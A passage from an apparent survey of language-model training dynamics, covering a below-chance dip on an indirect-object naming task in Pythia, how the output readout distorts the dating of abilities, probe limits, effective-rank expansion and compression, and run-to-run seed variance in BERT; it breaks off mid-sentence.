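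The error was not visible in the loss curve. On a fixed sample of text from the Pile, the loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The error would also be hard to notice in generated text, because the most probable next token was neither of the two names on 98.7% of the prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin found the same dip in nine PolyPythias runs of the 160M model, three with a new seed, three with a new data order and three with new initial weights. Accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7% and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. In the original 160M run, accuracy was 34.2% with new names and sentence templates. The model chose correctly on only one of 34 sentences written by hand with more varied syntax. Because picking the worst checkpoint could exaggerate a dip, they also picked it using one set of names and measured its accuracy with another. The same checkpoint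 had the lowest accuracy.

They attribute the error to two processes that develop at different times. Some heads copy the repeated name towards the output early on, when the head that will later suppress it hardly works. Strict induction would not produce this error, although it resembles the "Mrs Potter" error and step 2,000 falls within the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. At the final "to", an induction head would copy the word that followed the earlier "to", which is "the".

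### Replacing the state at John's second mention

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for which position in the prompt held the harmful information. They ran the 160M model on the usual sentence, but in layers 3 to 5 they replaced the hidden state at the second "John" with one from a matching sentence in which Alice gives the drink and no name is repeated.

At step 2,000, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. In the final model, it lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333. Information at this position therefore pushed the early model towards the wrong name, but the final model depended on it to predict the right name.

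A random vector of the same length had almost identical effects, +0.920 early and −4.126 at the end. So the result came from destroying the original state, not from introducing Alice's name. The researchers made the same random replacement at John's first mention, the token after it, and "Mary". Some of these effects were larger, but none changed sign between the two checkpoints. Since the intervention overwrites everything the model stores at the position, it can't isolate the harmful information.

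### Replacing the copying heads' output

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin took the 160M model at the low point and replaced the output of each of its 144 heads in turn. They selected the 21 heads whose replacement both raised the correct name's probability and improved its score relative to "John" and an unrelated third name. They then held this set fixed and tested it only on prompts with different names and templates.

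In the main test, they replaced the 21 heads' output at the end of the prompt with its average over many sentences without a repeated name. An average is much less likely to introduce a competing name than the output from a single sentence. The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.804. In the 410M and 1B models, where the same selection method picked 17 and 22 heads, the difference rose by 0.285 and 0.381. As a control, they built 200 other sets of heads in the 160M model with similar attention patterns and outputs. On a separate set of prompts, the best of these sets raised the difference by 0.056, while the selected heads raised it by 1.092.

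That result shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy a name. To test for copying, the researchers changed only what the heads read at John's first mention, replacing the value vectors there with those of another name. In the 160M model, John's logit fell by 2.025 and the other name's rose by 2.257. The larger models showed smaller changes in the same direction. The heads therefore promote whichever name they read, as expected if they copy it.

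The evidence is weakest on a stricter measure, which requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name as well as on "John". With the averaged outputs, the improvement was clearly above zero in the 160M and 410M models but not in the 1B model.

### Transplanting the suppressing head

In their last test, Dahiya and Blondin studied recovery by finding the head in each final model whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name. In the 160M model, this is head 9 in layer 8. At the end of the prompt, it places 93% of its attention on the second mention of John and strongly lowers John's logit. It placed under 1% of its attention there at step 2,000, but 85% by step 3,000.

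They copied this head's final weights into the model at its low point and left the rest of the network unchanged. This made the logit difference positive at all three model sizes. They then divided the gain from copying the weights by the total gain between the low point and the final model. For the 160M model, this share is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35%.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
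|---|---|---|---|
| Low point | step 2,000 | step 2,000 | step 1,000 |
| Accuracy at low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy after transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference after transplant | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Logit difference in final model | 3.790 | 3.093 | 3.226 |
| Share of improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

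Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the 160M model at 36% accuracy, so the head had yet to learn which tokens to attend to and what to output, rather than just needing a stronger output.

The head is important but is only part of the explanation. Replacing its output in the final 160M model cut the logit difference by 2.66, yet accuracy stayed at 78%. In the 410M model, Dahiya and Blondin recovered 88% of the improvement by also transplanting eight heads that promote the correct name.

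### Checks in GPT-2, OLMo and other tasks

The two Stanford GPT-2 runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined show a similar order of development. At step 1,500, both favoured the repeated name. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward block with its output for a sentence without repetition raised the logit difference by 1.123 in one run and 1.472 in the other. Replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. By the end of training, both replacements did substantial damage. The order recurred across the two runs, although a different head suppressed the repeated name in each. These runs had seen less than 1 billion tokens by step 1,500, whereas Pythia 160M had seen about 4.2 billion at its low point, so the number of tokens seen does not determine the timing here either.

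The evidence for OLMo-1B comes from two checkpoints. At step 1,000, or about 4 billion tokens, accuracy was 43.7% and the logit difference was −0.220. Replacing the state at the second mention improved the difference by only 0.045, although the 95% interval excluded zero. In the final model, the same replacement reduced it by 5.137. So the role of that state reversed in a third family of models. Two checkpoints can't show how deep OLMo's dip was or when it ended. Dahiya and Blondin also did not test for copying heads in either GPT-2 or OLMo.

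Models do not always go through a dip when they learn a task. In year completion, the role of the starting year's state reversed at all three Pythia sizes, but the 410M model was already above chance at the early checkpoint. In subject-verb agreement, replacing the state at a distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout training.

It is still unclear why copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on triples of symbols, where copying the last symbol was the usual rule and a repeated symbol was the rare exception. In all ten runs, the model scored below chance on the exceptions for part of training. Training data in which copying is usually right can therefore be enough to cause a dip, but this does not show that such data caused the dip in Pythia. They also trained two small models on ordinary web text. Both developed the wrong preference, but neither later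 recovered strongly.

### What a finished circuit reveals about its history

The circuit found at the end of training is a reasonable guide to how a Pythia model has handled the name task since the circuit formed, but a poor guide to what came before and to which heads performed the task along the way. At step 2,000, for example, 21 copying heads in Pythia 160M favoured the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin tested the same heads later in training by replacing their output with their output for a sentence with a different first name. The heads' effect eventually changed sign, and they began helping the model choose the right name. Someone with only the last checkpoint would correctly classify them as useful at that point, but would miss their earlier harmful effect.

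The final weights also don't show the order of events. Dahiya and Blondin saved checkpoints from a separate 160M run every 50 steps around the dip. In that run, the copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800, but a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

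## How the output layer distorts the dating of abilities

Most of the dates in the last two sections, including those for the name task, depend on logits. But as He, Shen and colleagues point out in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), logits come from an output layer that is still changing. A model that starts to answer correctly at step 1,000 may have had the necessary information earlier, but not an output layer that could turn it into the right answer.

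### One hidden state, two answers

The output layer is a matrix called the readout, or unembedding, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the last hidden state *h* and the token's row *w*. Both change between checkpoints, so a change in the logit has three parts:

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h\cdot w \;+\; h\cdot \Delta w \;+\; \Delta h\cdot \Delta w$$

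The first part comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from the two changing together. The logits alone don't show how large each part is.

In an invented two-dimensional example, a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Its hidden state is (1, 2) after a plural subject and (1, −2) after a singular one.

| | Row for "are" | Row for "is" | Logits after a plural subject | Logits after a singular subject |
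|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early readout | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | are 1.5, is 2 | are −0.5, is 0 |
| Final readout | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | are 2.5, is 1 | are −1.5, is 1 |

With the early readout, the model picks "is" both times, so it gets half the prompts right, which is no better than chance. With the final readout, the same hidden states give the right verb both times. The choice depends only on the difference between the two rows. Early in training this difference is (−0.5, 0), and the zero removes the effect of the entry that distinguishes plural from singular.

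Suppose training also moves the plural hidden state to (1, 3). The logit of "are" rises from 1.5 to 3.5. The change in the hidden state contributes 0.5 of this increase, the change in the readout 1.0 and the joint term 0.5.

He and colleagues found a real case in Pythia 1B with the same prompt. At step 1,000, the model's own readout favours "is", but the final readout applied to the same hidden state favours "are".

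### Readout swaps and linear probes

That comparison is a readout swap. The researchers keep a hidden state fixed and multiply it by another checkpoint's readout, so any change in the answer comes from the readout. They also try many intermediate readouts on each task and report the best one. Because they pick it after seeing the scores, its accuracy is an upper limit on what any one of those readouts could achieve.

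The second diagnostic is a linear probe trained to recover the correct label from the hidden state. The probe can learn whichever direction best separates plural from singular, whereas the model can only use the difference between its output-layer rows for "are" and "is". If the probe succeeds and the model fails, the hidden state contains the information but the model's output doesn't yet reflect it.

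### When the readout reorganises

To follow the whole readout, He and colleagues fitted a sparse dictionary to its rows at 32 checkpoints. The dictionary approximates each row as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, each of which applies to a group of tokens. A token's feature strengths are fixed for the entire run, but each feature's direction and length can change between checkpoints, which shows when the feature grows, shrinks or rotates. The dictionaries account for 81% to 92% of the variance, and each row uses about 1% to 2% of the features on average.

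The researchers then looked for the period in which six measures of change were all high at the same time. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, it ran from step 512 to about step 1,600 (1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens). To test whether the overlap was a coincidence, they shifted the six series in time at random. Few shifts produced an equally strong peak (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). Of 21 dictionaries fitted with different settings and seeds, 20 gave the same period.

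The window's exact boundaries mean less than this agreement suggests. The researchers fixed its width in advance at roughly a factor of three in steps, and it contains only two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. Simpler measures that use no dictionary put the largest movement slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512.

The rows also come to reflect word meaning at about this time. In Pythia 160M, probes could recover all 35 tested word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the readout rows by step 1,000. They still recovered 34 when the researchers did not split variants such as "dog" and "Dog" between the two halves of the test. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares distances between token vectors with human ratings of word similarity in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. The match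 approached its final level within 10,000 steps, which independently supports early organisation in general, but not a window as narrow as the one in Pythia's smaller models.

OLMo 2 7B fits the pattern only loosely. Its score peaks between steps 9,000 and 28,000, 1% to 3% of the way through pretraining, compared with 0.4% to 1.1% in Pythia. Measured in tokens, the peak comes about 35 times later. It also doesn't stand out clearly from the random shifts (p = 0.12), and the readout grows more gradually. Few of OLMo's features peak early and fade, but such features also almost disappear from Pythia 1B when the dictionary leaves out the earliest checkpoints.

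### Subject number at step 512

The gap between probe and output is clearest in subject-verb agreement. The table shows accuracy on choices between two words, so random guessing would score 50%. "Best other readout" excludes the final readout.

| Task and model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 | Model, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
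| "The keys to the cabinet", 6.9B | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| "The keys to the cabinet", 1B | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| "The author that admires the senators", 1B | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% | 79% |
| "herself" or "himself", 6.9B | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

On the simple sentences, the models' own accuracy had risen by the next checkpoint, step 1,000. The probe was clearly ahead at only one checkpoint, so the suite can't show how long its lead lasted. With the reflexive pronouns, however, the probe and the models improved at about the same time.

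An immature readout does not fully explain the gap. At step 512, even the best alternative readout scored no better than chance, so the hidden states also had to change before any of those readouts could produce the right verb. On the relative clauses, the gap never closed. The finished 6.9B model scored 75% with its own readout and 79% with the best alternative, even though a probe was almost perfect.

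The readout has a more visible effect at step 1,000. In Pythia 1B, replacing the readout at that step with the final one raised accuracy on the simple sentences from 80% to 92.5%. When He and colleagues then rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, so the gain depended on the orientation of the whole matrix, not just on how its rows relate to each other.

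Later readouts also helped with ordinary text, but mostly outside English. On Wikipedia passages in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss for step-256 hidden states by 1.50. English made up only 2.3% of this text, while Pythia's training data is about 97% English. On the English passages, the best swap lowered the loss by 0.05, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73.

The swaps suggest that the readout is not the main cause of the below-chance period on the name task. At Pythia 1B's low point, step 1,000, accuracy was about 38% with the model's own readout. Applying the final readout to the same hidden states raised it to about 46%, which is still below chance.

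### Changing the readout's learning rate

Swaps can't show whether a readout that learns faster would make an ability appear earlier during training. To test this, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, with the same initial weights and data order. In three of them, the readout's learning rate was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the rest of the network's. The fourth used the normal rate but a warm-up of 715 steps instead of 1,430.

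| | 0.25× | 1× | 4× | 1×, short warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median step at which a feature peaks | 128 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Step by which the probe's lead disappears | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Final validation loss | 3.405 | 3.381 | 3.369 | 3.350 |

The probe in this experiment predicted which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token would belong to. Its lead over the model at steps 256 and 512 was largest with the slowest readout and smallest with the fastest. In the slowest run, applying the step-512 readout to step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 0.91, and this gain remained in the rotation test. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with that checkpoint's own readout.

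After 0.27 billion tokens, the 4× run's loss was 1.20 lower than the 1× run's. By the end, all four losses were within 0.06 of each other. Someone comparing training recipes early on could therefore prefer the one with the faster readout, even though it had almost no lasting advantage.

Halving the warm-up left the median peak at step 64, though the probe's early lead shrank somewhat. The checkpoints near that step are at powers of two, so a small shift in the peak could have gone unnoticed. Belrose and colleagues tried a longer warm-up, which also had little effect.

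This is causal evidence that the readout's learning rate affects timing, but it comes from one run per setting. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models and about 10% in Pythia 1B, so its influence may be weaker in larger models. The intervention also changes the hidden states, because the gradients that train the earlier layers pass through the readout. The experiment did not test subject number, so it doesn't show that a faster-learning readout would have changed the dates in the agreement experiment.

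Some models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and score output tokens. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), gradients from the output layer dominate this matrix early in training. Any lag might therefore look different in these models, but Pythia and OLMo 2 7B can't show whether it does because they keep the two matrices separate.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

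A probe's success may reveal little about the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising words, and that a model may not use a feature that a probe can decode. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a true/false probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of the model's answers, while removing features that the probe and the model shared changed up to 27%.

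He and colleagues ruled out the simpler versions of this objection. They tested the subject-number probe on nouns absent from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which nouns are plural. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of hidden states, stayed near chance, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 56%. The step-0 probes did reveal a problem with other tasks, such as the name task, where a probe scored about 92% on the untrained 6.9B model. The probe's early lead on that task is therefore poor evidence of learning.

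None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. A separate test on Pythia 1B gives more direct evidence. Researchers removed eight directions linked to verb choice from the model's hidden states at step 1,000. This reduced the states' length by at most 1% but lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 50%, so the model was using information along those directions. By then it was already choosing the right verb most of the time, so the result doesn't show that it used subject number at step 512.

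In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested at several checkpoints whether Pythia models use the answers that probes can decode from their hidden states. Each prompt listed pairs of words, and the model had to name the word paired with one of them. When the model was wrong, they pushed its hidden state towards the answer the probe had decoded. In Pythia 1.4B, this corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000, compared with 5 for a random push. At the end of training, it corrected 174 of 271, compared with 21 for a random push. Better probes may explain part of the improvement, but at step 1,000 even pushing towards the correct answer fixed only 9 errors.

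The readout can preserve information that the model doesn't express in its choice of word. In the invented example, the early logit of "is" is 2 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. A classifier given the logits could recover the subject's number, even though the model always chooses "is".

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports the same order. On all eight tasks tested, probes could extract the right token at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it.

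### Probes that saturate early

Dating abilities by probe accuracy instead of by the model's output would create another problem, because probe accuracy can reach its ceiling very early. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000. The main task was to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there, so it could not show later changes.

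Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the hidden states and recorded the critical noise, the smallest tested level σ that brought a probe's accuracy below 60%:

$$\sigma^*=\min\{\sigma:\ \text{accuracy with noise } \sigma < 0.6\}$$

A low value means that the representation is fragile. The average fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of this apparent decline came from a change in the scale of the hidden states. A fixed amount of noise does more damage when the hidden states' values are small. After each layer's hidden states were rescaled to a standard size, the average barely moved, from 13.8 to 15.0.

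The measure can still distinguish models that have the same probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on either fairy tales and fables, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or ordinary prose. Probe accuracy ended at 74% to 75% in every case, but the repeated statements produced the most fragile representations. With scale controlled, their critical noise was 1.37, compared with 1.75 for the stories and 1.87 for the prose. The difference between the repeated statements and the stories was only just distinguishable from zero.

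When a probe first succeeds also depends on the test sentences. Average probe accuracy passed 70% at step 1,000 for morally loaded words, 2,000 for positive and negative adjectives, 5,000 for moral judgements that depend on context, and 6,000 for grammatical errors. A classifier that used only which words were present scored 86%, 80%, 63% and 59% on the same four tasks. Probes thus reached 70% earlier on tasks where the words alone better predicted the answer.

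For judgements that depend on context, such as lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother, Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter test, training the probe on three types of sentence and testing it on a fourth that shared almost none of their telltale words. The probe's accuracy rose from 55% at the start of pretraining to 67% at step 2,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. On the finished model it reached 85%, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier.

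## Expansion and compression of internal representations in Pythia and OLMo

Besides probing a model's hidden states for particular properties, researchers measure the states' overall shape, especially how many directions they vary in. In Pythia and OLMo 2 models, this number falls early in pretraining, then rises, and then falls again. Benchmark scores improve during the later rise and fall, but there is little evidence that the change in shape causes the improvement.

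### Counting the directions in use

A researcher can run thousands of passages through a checkpoint and record one hidden state for each. If each state has 2,048 entries, the states form a cloud of points in 2,048 dimensions. The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the cloud's variances along them. The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum.

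To find the effective rank, the researcher divides each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, which gives shares *p*, and takes the exponential of the shares' entropy:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

In this invented example, two clouds in four dimensions both have a total variance of 10:

| | Eigenvalues | Shares | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 4.00 |
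| One dominant direction | 9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.97, then 0.01 each | 0.168 | 1.18 |

Both clouds have an ordinary rank of 4 because they vary at least slightly in all four directions. The effective rank gives little weight to the three weak directions. It also does not depend on overall size, so doubling every hidden state would not change it.

### Three stages in Pythia and OLMo 2

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, applies this measure to Pythia models from 160M to 12B parameters and to OLMo 2 1B and 7B. At each checkpoint, they took the last layer's state at the last token of 15,000 web passages. They found three stages:

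1. Collapse: the effective rank falls quickly while the learning rate is warming up. Warm-up lasts 1,430 steps (3.0 billion tokens) in Pythia and 2,000 steps (8.4 billion) in OLMo 2 7B.
2. Expansion: the effective rank grows by a factor of two to three.
3. Compression: the effective rank falls again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions.

The whole sequence occurs within 300 billion training tokens in Pythia and about 4 trillion in OLMo 2. Li and colleagues plot the change from expansion to compression but do not give a token count for it. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so the change is not visible in the loss curve.

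They also reproduced the sequence in a much simpler linear model that sorts inputs into classes, much as a language model assigns a next token to each context. The simple model separated the common classes first, and its effective rank rose as its predictions for them became more confident. When it later separated the rare classes, it reused existing directions, especially the strongest one. Compression appeared only if some classes were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes, both of which are true of language models. It disappeared when the loss was squared error.

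The equations show what this explanation requires. The strength σ of direction *i* changes at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_i=-\eta\,g_i\,\sigma_i$$

where η is the learning rate and *g* measures how far the prediction errors line up with that direction. Strong directions therefore grow faster in absolute terms. But if *g* were the same for all directions, they would all grow by the same percentage and the effective rank would stay constant. Compression also needs the errors to line up more with the strongest directions.

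### The link to memorisation and test scores

Li and colleagues connect expansion with learning short phrases, because the models match n-gram statistics most closely late in the expansion stage. Their n-gram model uses the longest preceding sequence that occurs in the training corpus. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this sequence was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases.

After the peak, the match levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both expansion and compression. TriviaQA accuracy rose suddenly at about the time the match levelled off, so most of its improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to use longer contexts. But TriviaQA also depends heavily on recalling facts, so the models may simply have learned more facts by then.

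Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlates negatively with effective rank, at between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia models and at −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B. But both quantities change as training continues, so they could correlate without either affecting the other. SciQ accuracy also rose during expansion, when effective rank was rising, so a falling rank can't be necessary for improvement.

Removing the ten strongest directions from Pythia 1B's hidden states hardly changed its SciQ accuracy, which went from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Results for OLMo 2 7B were similar. The models' answers therefore depend on many weaker directions, which fits poorly with the idea that compression helps by concentrating variance in the strongest ones.

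### Compression measured as lost information

Another way to define compression is by how much information about the input a model discards. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured this using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideally compressed state would keep only the information about the preceding text that helps predict what follows. They track how close a model comes to this ideal with a ratio:

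$$\text{optimality}=\frac{I(\text{hidden state};\ \text{following text})}{I(\text{hidden state};\ \text{preceding text})}$$

The ideal value is 1. To estimate the information, they compare the direction of each hidden state with 100 random directions and divide the state's weight among them by similarity. They average these weights over all states to get a distribution, then subtract from its entropy the average entropy among states that share the same token or short sequence. The estimates cover every layer but only up to four tokens of context, because longer sequences are too rare.

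In OLMo 2 7B and 32B, information about both the preceding and the following text first increased. As the loss flattened, the models discarded information about the input and moved towards the ideal ratio. This slow compression took up most of pretraining. OLMo 2 1B completed the expansion, then oscillated and drifted away from the ideal ratio. SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on 11 trillion tokens, compressed somewhat but did not approach the ideal ratio either. Two smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, though their public checkpoints start late enough to have missed some of the change.

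The two methods agree on the order of the stages in some models, but not on when compression begins or whether it happens at all:

| Model | Effective rank, Li and colleagues | Information, Conklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | expansion, compression, possibly another round late in training | expansion, then long compression |
| OLMo 2 1B | expansion, compression | expansion, then drift away from the ideal |
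| Pythia 1.4B | expansion, compression | expansion, compression |
| Pythia 6.9B | expansion, compression | still expanding late in training |

These results can all be correct because the methods measure different things. Suppose four equally common tokens each have their own fixed hidden state. The state then carries two bits of information about the token, whether the four states lie on a line (effective rank 1) or spread evenly over three dimensions (effective rank 3). The effective rank of a model's hidden states can therefore fall without the model discarding any information.

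Conklin and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2 1B is too small to compress 4 trillion tokens of text and that Pythia 6.9B was trained on too few tokens. The number of training tokens per parameter is consistent with this, at about 43 for Pythia 6.9B, 210 for Pythia 1.4B and 560 for OLMo 2 7B, but around 4,000 for OLMo 2 1B and 6,500 for SmolLM2 1.7B. The models in the middle of this range compressed best. This is a hypothesis to test on other suites, because the comparison covers only five models and their training recipes differ.

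### Following individual features

Neither measure shows what a model learns as its representations expand. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for individual features in a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B. For each model, they fitted one sparse dictionary to hidden states from 32 checkpoints at once. As in He and colleagues' dictionary for the readout, a feature's vector can change direction between checkpoints. If the vector's length is near zero at a checkpoint, the feature is absent there.

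Some features existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. At about the same time, the features' directions changed so much that they were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. After that they rotated slowly. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports similar timing in Pythia 160M and 410M, where features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

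In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, but most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appeared much earlier, soon after 2 billion tokens. The dates aren't directly comparable, because an attention head can begin copying well before a strong induction feature appears in the dictionary for one middle layer. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features in Pythia 160M. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

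In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used fewer checkpoints but tested which features affected a task. They studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual model BLOOM 1B, choosing checkpoints around changes in grammatical accuracy or in the hidden states. The Pythia checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect.

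In a dictionary fitted to Pythia's last three chosen checkpoints, a feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. The plural-noun feature's effect on the task therefore appeared mainly between 1 and 4 billion tokens, but three checkpoints are too few to date it more precisely. The shares also don't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so they wouldn't show a reversal like that of the copying heads in the name task.

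In OLMo 1B, accuracy mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the hidden states kept changing until 3 trillion. So a model's representations can keep changing long after its score on a particular test stops improving.

### Distinct stages or a smooth curve

The turning points in effective rank do not by themselves show that training has distinct stages, because a smooth curve with a minimum followed by a maximum can be divided into a fall, a rise and another fall. Li and colleagues saw signs of another expansion and compression late in OLMo 2 7B's training, so the number of stages may depend on how long the run lasts. The features don't mark a clear boundary either, since Ge and colleagues found that some emerged abruptly and others gradually.

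The best evidence for a sudden transition comes from Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They measured, layer by layer, how much a document's hidden states differ from those of other documents and how many directions its tokens vary in. In eight finished models, these two measures ended in the same small region of values. In Pythia 1.4B, the share of deep-layer states in this region jumped from almost zero to a large majority between training steps 256 and 512. Over the same interval, the change each layer made to the hidden states stopped depending on the change made by the previous layer.

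Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, like those in physics. But steps 256 and 512 are consecutive Pythia checkpoints, more than 500 million tokens apart, so a gradual change between them would look the same. The share could also jump if many states moved smoothly across the region's boundary at about the same time. A third measure, which tracks how strongly the paths of different documents converge, changed without a jump. The proposed transition happened during warm-up and does not mark the later turn from expansion to compression.

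### Layers, text and the learning rate

Li and colleagues found the same three stages in intermediate layers, on other evaluation texts, and with different numbers and lengths of passages. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four 254M-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text and also saw expansion followed by compression. The timing of the turning point and the size of the change varied between groups of layers. The order therefore holds across layers, but the timing measured in the last layer may not apply to the others.

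The role of the learning rate is less clear. The initial collapse happens during warm-up, when the network is also learning its first and simplest patterns, so either the warm-up or this early learning could be responsible. Compression in Pythia and OLMo 2 also happens while the learning rate is changing, in this case falling. The equations for the linear model use a constant rate, which suggests that compression does not require the rate to fall. Apertus and most of the K2-Horizon models could help test this, since they keep the learning rate constant for long stretches.

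### Whether compression improves a model

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models and found a correlation of 0.52 between the optimality ratio and average benchmark scores. The correlation is useful for predicting performance, but it does not show that compression during a run raised any model's score, because the models also differed in their data and training.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by varying the training settings of 108 models with 4 million to 75 million non-embedding parameters. They mainly measured the effective rank of the readout matrix, which can behave differently from the effective rank of the hidden states. The best models often had a high effective rank, but among 28-million-parameter models with almost the same loss, it ranged from about 40% to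 80% of its maximum.

Changing the training settings could also raise rank while making performance worse. Larger batches raised the readout's effective rank, but beyond a certain size they increased the loss. Models that ended training at 10% of their peak learning rate had higher rank and higher loss than those whose learning rate fell close to zero. The effective rank of the last layer's hidden states varied less between settings and did not reliably predict performance either. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these measures mostly reflect how a model was trained. But their models were very small, and they did not test whether compression helps within a single run.

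Cheng and colleagues compared four models that differed in what they trained on first. One trained on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before ordinary text. It had the lowest effective rank of the four during compression, and after training it reached 87.4% accuracy on 17 simple language tasks, versus 77.3% for a model with no preliminary training. This fits the idea that compact representations help, but the logic training could have separately improved the scores and lowered the rank. A model trained first on artificial bracket languages predicted ordinary text as well as the logic-trained model without such a low rank. Each condition had only one full training run.

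## How far runs with different random seeds agree

Many of the results so far come from a single training run per model size or setting, so a run with another seed might not reproduce them. Comparisons between seeds suggest that accuracy on standard tests is usually similar across runs. Individual answers, predictions of rare words and measures of bias vary much more.

### BERT results that depend on the run

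Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned their 25 BERT models, training each one further on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary examples of that task, two models from different pretraining runs gave the same answer 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for two models from the same pretraining run fine-tuned with different seeds.

The gap was wider on a harder set of examples, in which superficial cues point to the wrong answer. Agreement on this set was 81.9% across pretraining runs and 88.3% within a single run. Accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed, so researchers who each had only one run could have reached quite different conclusions about how well BERT handles such sentences.

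Gender bias varied even more. Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers on top of BERT to identify which person a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the gender skew in a classifier's predictions for each occupation and US employment statistics. Accuracy was 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

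Some of this range came from training the classifiers. To estimate how much, the researchers trained five classifiers per BERT run and averaged their scores. The averages varied by ±0.11 between runs, while the averages of random groups of five classifiers varied by only ±0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining.

### Resampling seeds and test items together

A score depends on chance in two ways, through the seeds and through the test items. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from both:

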